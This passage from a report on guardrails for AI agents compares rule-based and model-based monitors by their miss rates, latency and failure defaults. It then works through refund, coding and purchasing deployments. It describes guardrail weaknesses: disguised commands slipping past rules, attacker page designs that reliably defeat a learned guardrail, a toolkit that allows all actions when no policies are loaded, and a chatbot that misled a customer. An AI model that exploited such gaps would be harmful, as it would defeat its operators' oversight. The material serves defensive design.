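| 300 actions, first paper | Rules, then a model for everything not blocked | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| 630 actions, second paper | Rules only | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| 630 actions, second paper | Rules, then a model that can only tighten the verdict, and only when confident | 0.9% | 2.1% |
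| 189 unfamiliar actions, second paper | Rules only | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| 189 unfamiliar actions, second paper | Model alone (Claude Opus 4.8) | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Yang counts a dangerous action as missed if it receives only a warning, and a safe action as flagged if it receives any verdict except "allow". In the first experiment, misses fell from 7 to 1 out of 129, but flagged safe actions rose from 3 to 12 out of 133. The median delay rose from 1.7 milliseconds to about 1.5 seconds. Yang found that the model tended to flag routine but unusual commands because it had no information about the project or its environments.

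In a small pilot, the model checked only the cases where the rules had returned a warning or a request for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added about 30% of the extra false alarms, which implies a miss rate of roughly 1.7% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 4.3%. The weakness of this design is that it relies on the rules to flag doubtful cases. By default, AgentTrust allows an action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so the model would never check it.

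The second paper's selective design did better, cutting misses from 21 to 3 out of 344 with no increase in false alarms. These results are probably optimistic because Yang reports the best model and setting for each test set, chose the confidence thresholds by hand, and had earlier added rules after seeing some of the 630 cases. The 189 unfamiliar actions are a harder test, and a second annotator labelled them independently. The rules missed more than half of the dangerous ones, so Yang relied mainly on the model for these actions.

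Yang argues that writing more rules can't close this gap, since an engineer debugging a system and a thief may use the same command to read a secret. Adding handwritten rules for cloud systems raised accuracy on the unfamiliar actions from 48% to 56%, with no gain in three categories, including database actions. But accuracy rose by 12 and 13 percentage points in two other categories that Yang labels as dependent on intent, so rules can help more in such cases than Yang claims. A model can't distinguish two identical commands either, unless it receives the user's request or other context. All these tests used prepared cases instead of live traffic.

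### Delay, upkeep and failure

Microsoft reports that its toolkit barely delays a single agent's action, but that each message between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of identity checks and the network. A guardrail model that takes 1.5 seconds per check hardly delays one refund, but it adds five minutes to a coding session if it checks 200 commands one after another.

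Rules also cost little to run once written. *NOMOS* compiled the airline policy with 40 calls to a leading commercial model, which cost $1.02, and needed no further calls to enforce it. In the same tests, having a language model check each proposed change took 347 calls, and task success did not differ significantly. With a locally run model as the checker, the agent succeeded on all five attempts at 16% of tasks, compared with 32% under the compiled rules. A model checker is therefore hard to recommend for requirements that code can decide. Operators who use rules will spend more on staff time to review them whenever the policy or a tool changes than on running them. A learned guardrail needs a model call for each decision and fresh tests on the operator's own traffic.

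Every guardrail also needs a setting for what happens when it fails. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns an agent's instructions into Cedar rules, describes a system that blocks all actions if the policy engine has an error. AgentTrust holds an action for review if its model is unreachable. Microsoft's toolkit also denies actions when an error occurs, but it allows everything if the developer forgets to load any policies. Its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed" in that case. Developers can find such gaps by switching off each part in turn and checking what the agent can still do.

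### An airline refund agent

Fixed rules work well for an airline's refund agent. The hardest harms to undo are a payment to the wrong person, a cancelled seat that somebody else then buys, and a reply that contains another passenger's details.

The developer starts with the tools. The refund tool should accept a booking number and an amount, and send money only to the original payment method, so the agent can't choose who receives it. The agent doesn't need web access or a tool for arbitrary database queries. Rules in front of the remaining tools check who owns the ticket, how much the airline can still refund and whether the fare conditions allow it. Network limits let the harness connect only to the booking system and the model's provider.

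Rules like these don't cover requirements about what a reply says, such as the ban on unsupported statements. Breaking those requirements can be expensive too. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. The developer can use fixed text for anything about a customer's right to a refund and have a model check the other replies. Staff decide on large refunds and on claims that the database can't confirm, such as illness. If staff can't reliably judge those claims from the chat, the agent should only collect the documents and leave the decision to a specialist.

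If the booking database is unavailable, the engine should refuse the refund and hand the conversation to staff. If the model that checks replies is unavailable, the agent can send a standard message. These checks add little delay for a chat, because the rules take milliseconds and the model runs once per reply. When the fare policy changes, the airline updates the rules and tests them on old conversations before using them with customers.

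### A coding agent on a company laptop

Confinement has to be the main guardrail for a coding agent. The developer can usually restore project files through version control, but leaked keys and deletions in production systems are much worse.

The company keeps production credentials away from the agent and gives the agent a token that can push only to its own branch. The rule protecting the main branch belongs on the code-hosting server, where it applies no matter what runs on the laptop. A sandbox lets the agent write only to the project folder, hides folders that contain keys, and blocks connections to unapproved destinations without asking the user.

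A model then checks actions that reach beyond the sandbox, such as deleting a remote branch. If the company's agents attempted, say, 50 overreaching actions a month, eight or nine would get through at Anthropic's miss rate of 17%. That may be tolerable if the company can restore every deleted branch, but not if each miss exposes customer data. Rules can also screen the commands first, as long as the software decodes disguised ones. When Yang switched off AgentTrust's decoding step, the rules' miss rate on the 630 actions rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

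A colleague reviews code before it enters the main branch, and a person approves each production release. Many companies already require both, so using an agent adds few new approval steps. If a task needs customer records, the company can give the agent a copy without personal details.

If the sandbox can't start, no commands should run. If the judge is unavailable, the agent can keep working inside the sandbox but must not act outside it. The delay from the judge's checks is manageable if most commands stay inside the sandbox. If one command in ten needs a 1.5-second check, a 200-command session takes 30 seconds longer. Someone has to keep the lists of approved destinations and hidden folders up to date.

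### A web purchasing agent

An agent that can buy from any shop works in the most open of these three environments, but its operator still controls the money. The operator gives it a separate browser profile without webmail or saved logins, fixes the delivery address and caps each purchase at $200. The payment account, or software that holds the card details, has to enforce the cap so the agent can't bypass it.

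In a hypothetical deployment, a learned guardrail judges whether each purchase an agent makes fits the user's request. Agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, each with a single purchase, and 100 of these purchases are harmful. The guardrail misses 10% of the harmful purchases and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others.

| | Harmful | Legitimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proposed | 100 | 99,900 |
| Blocked | 90 | about 500 |
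| Allowed | 10 | about 99,400 |

The ten harmful purchases that get past the guardrail can cost at most 10 × $200 = $2,000. With the cap alone, the loss could reach $20,000, so the guardrail saves up to $18,000 but mistakenly blocks about 500 purchases. At that maximum saving, it is worth having if each mistaken block costs less than about $36. If a typical harmful purchase costs only $50, the break-even point falls to $9.

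About 85% of the blocks are mistaken, so the agent should ask the user about a suspicious purchase instead of refusing it. It would ask about 590 questions per 100,000 tasks, few enough for users to take each one seriously. A careless user could still approve a harmful purchase, so $2,000 would no longer be a firm limit.

The $2,000 estimate is also based on exactly ten misses. If attackers find a page design that always gets past the learned guardrail, all 100 purchases could go through, and the attackers would have reason to try more. A monthly spending limit on each account caps the loss no matter how often the learned guardrail is wrong. It also limits the loss when an agent makes many small purchases in one task.

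A check that takes a second or two adds little to the time an agent spends loading pages. If the guardrail is unavailable, the agent can leave the goods in the basket. The operator has to repeat its tests regularly.

The choice is different if the 100 harmful actions send private data to strangers. Ten leaks a month would get through, and a spending cap wouldn't limit the damage from any of them. To expect no more than one leak a year from 1,200 attempts, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.08%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,600 varied harmful test cases with no misses, and attackers could still try something the tests didn't include.

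To guard against leaks, the operator therefore has to limit which emails, documents and other data the agent can open. Shops need the user's name and address, but ordinary code can fill these in on approved sites without showing them to the model. If the list of shops is fixed, the operator can block the form from going to any other site. If users want to buy anywhere, they can approve each new shop first, though they may still approve a convincing fake that then gets their address.

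Some users will want the agent to search their email for past orders. The operator can give that job to a second agent that has no web access and may return only a product number in a fixed format. If the task can't be split this way, the operator shouldn't give one agent access to both the mailbox and the open web.
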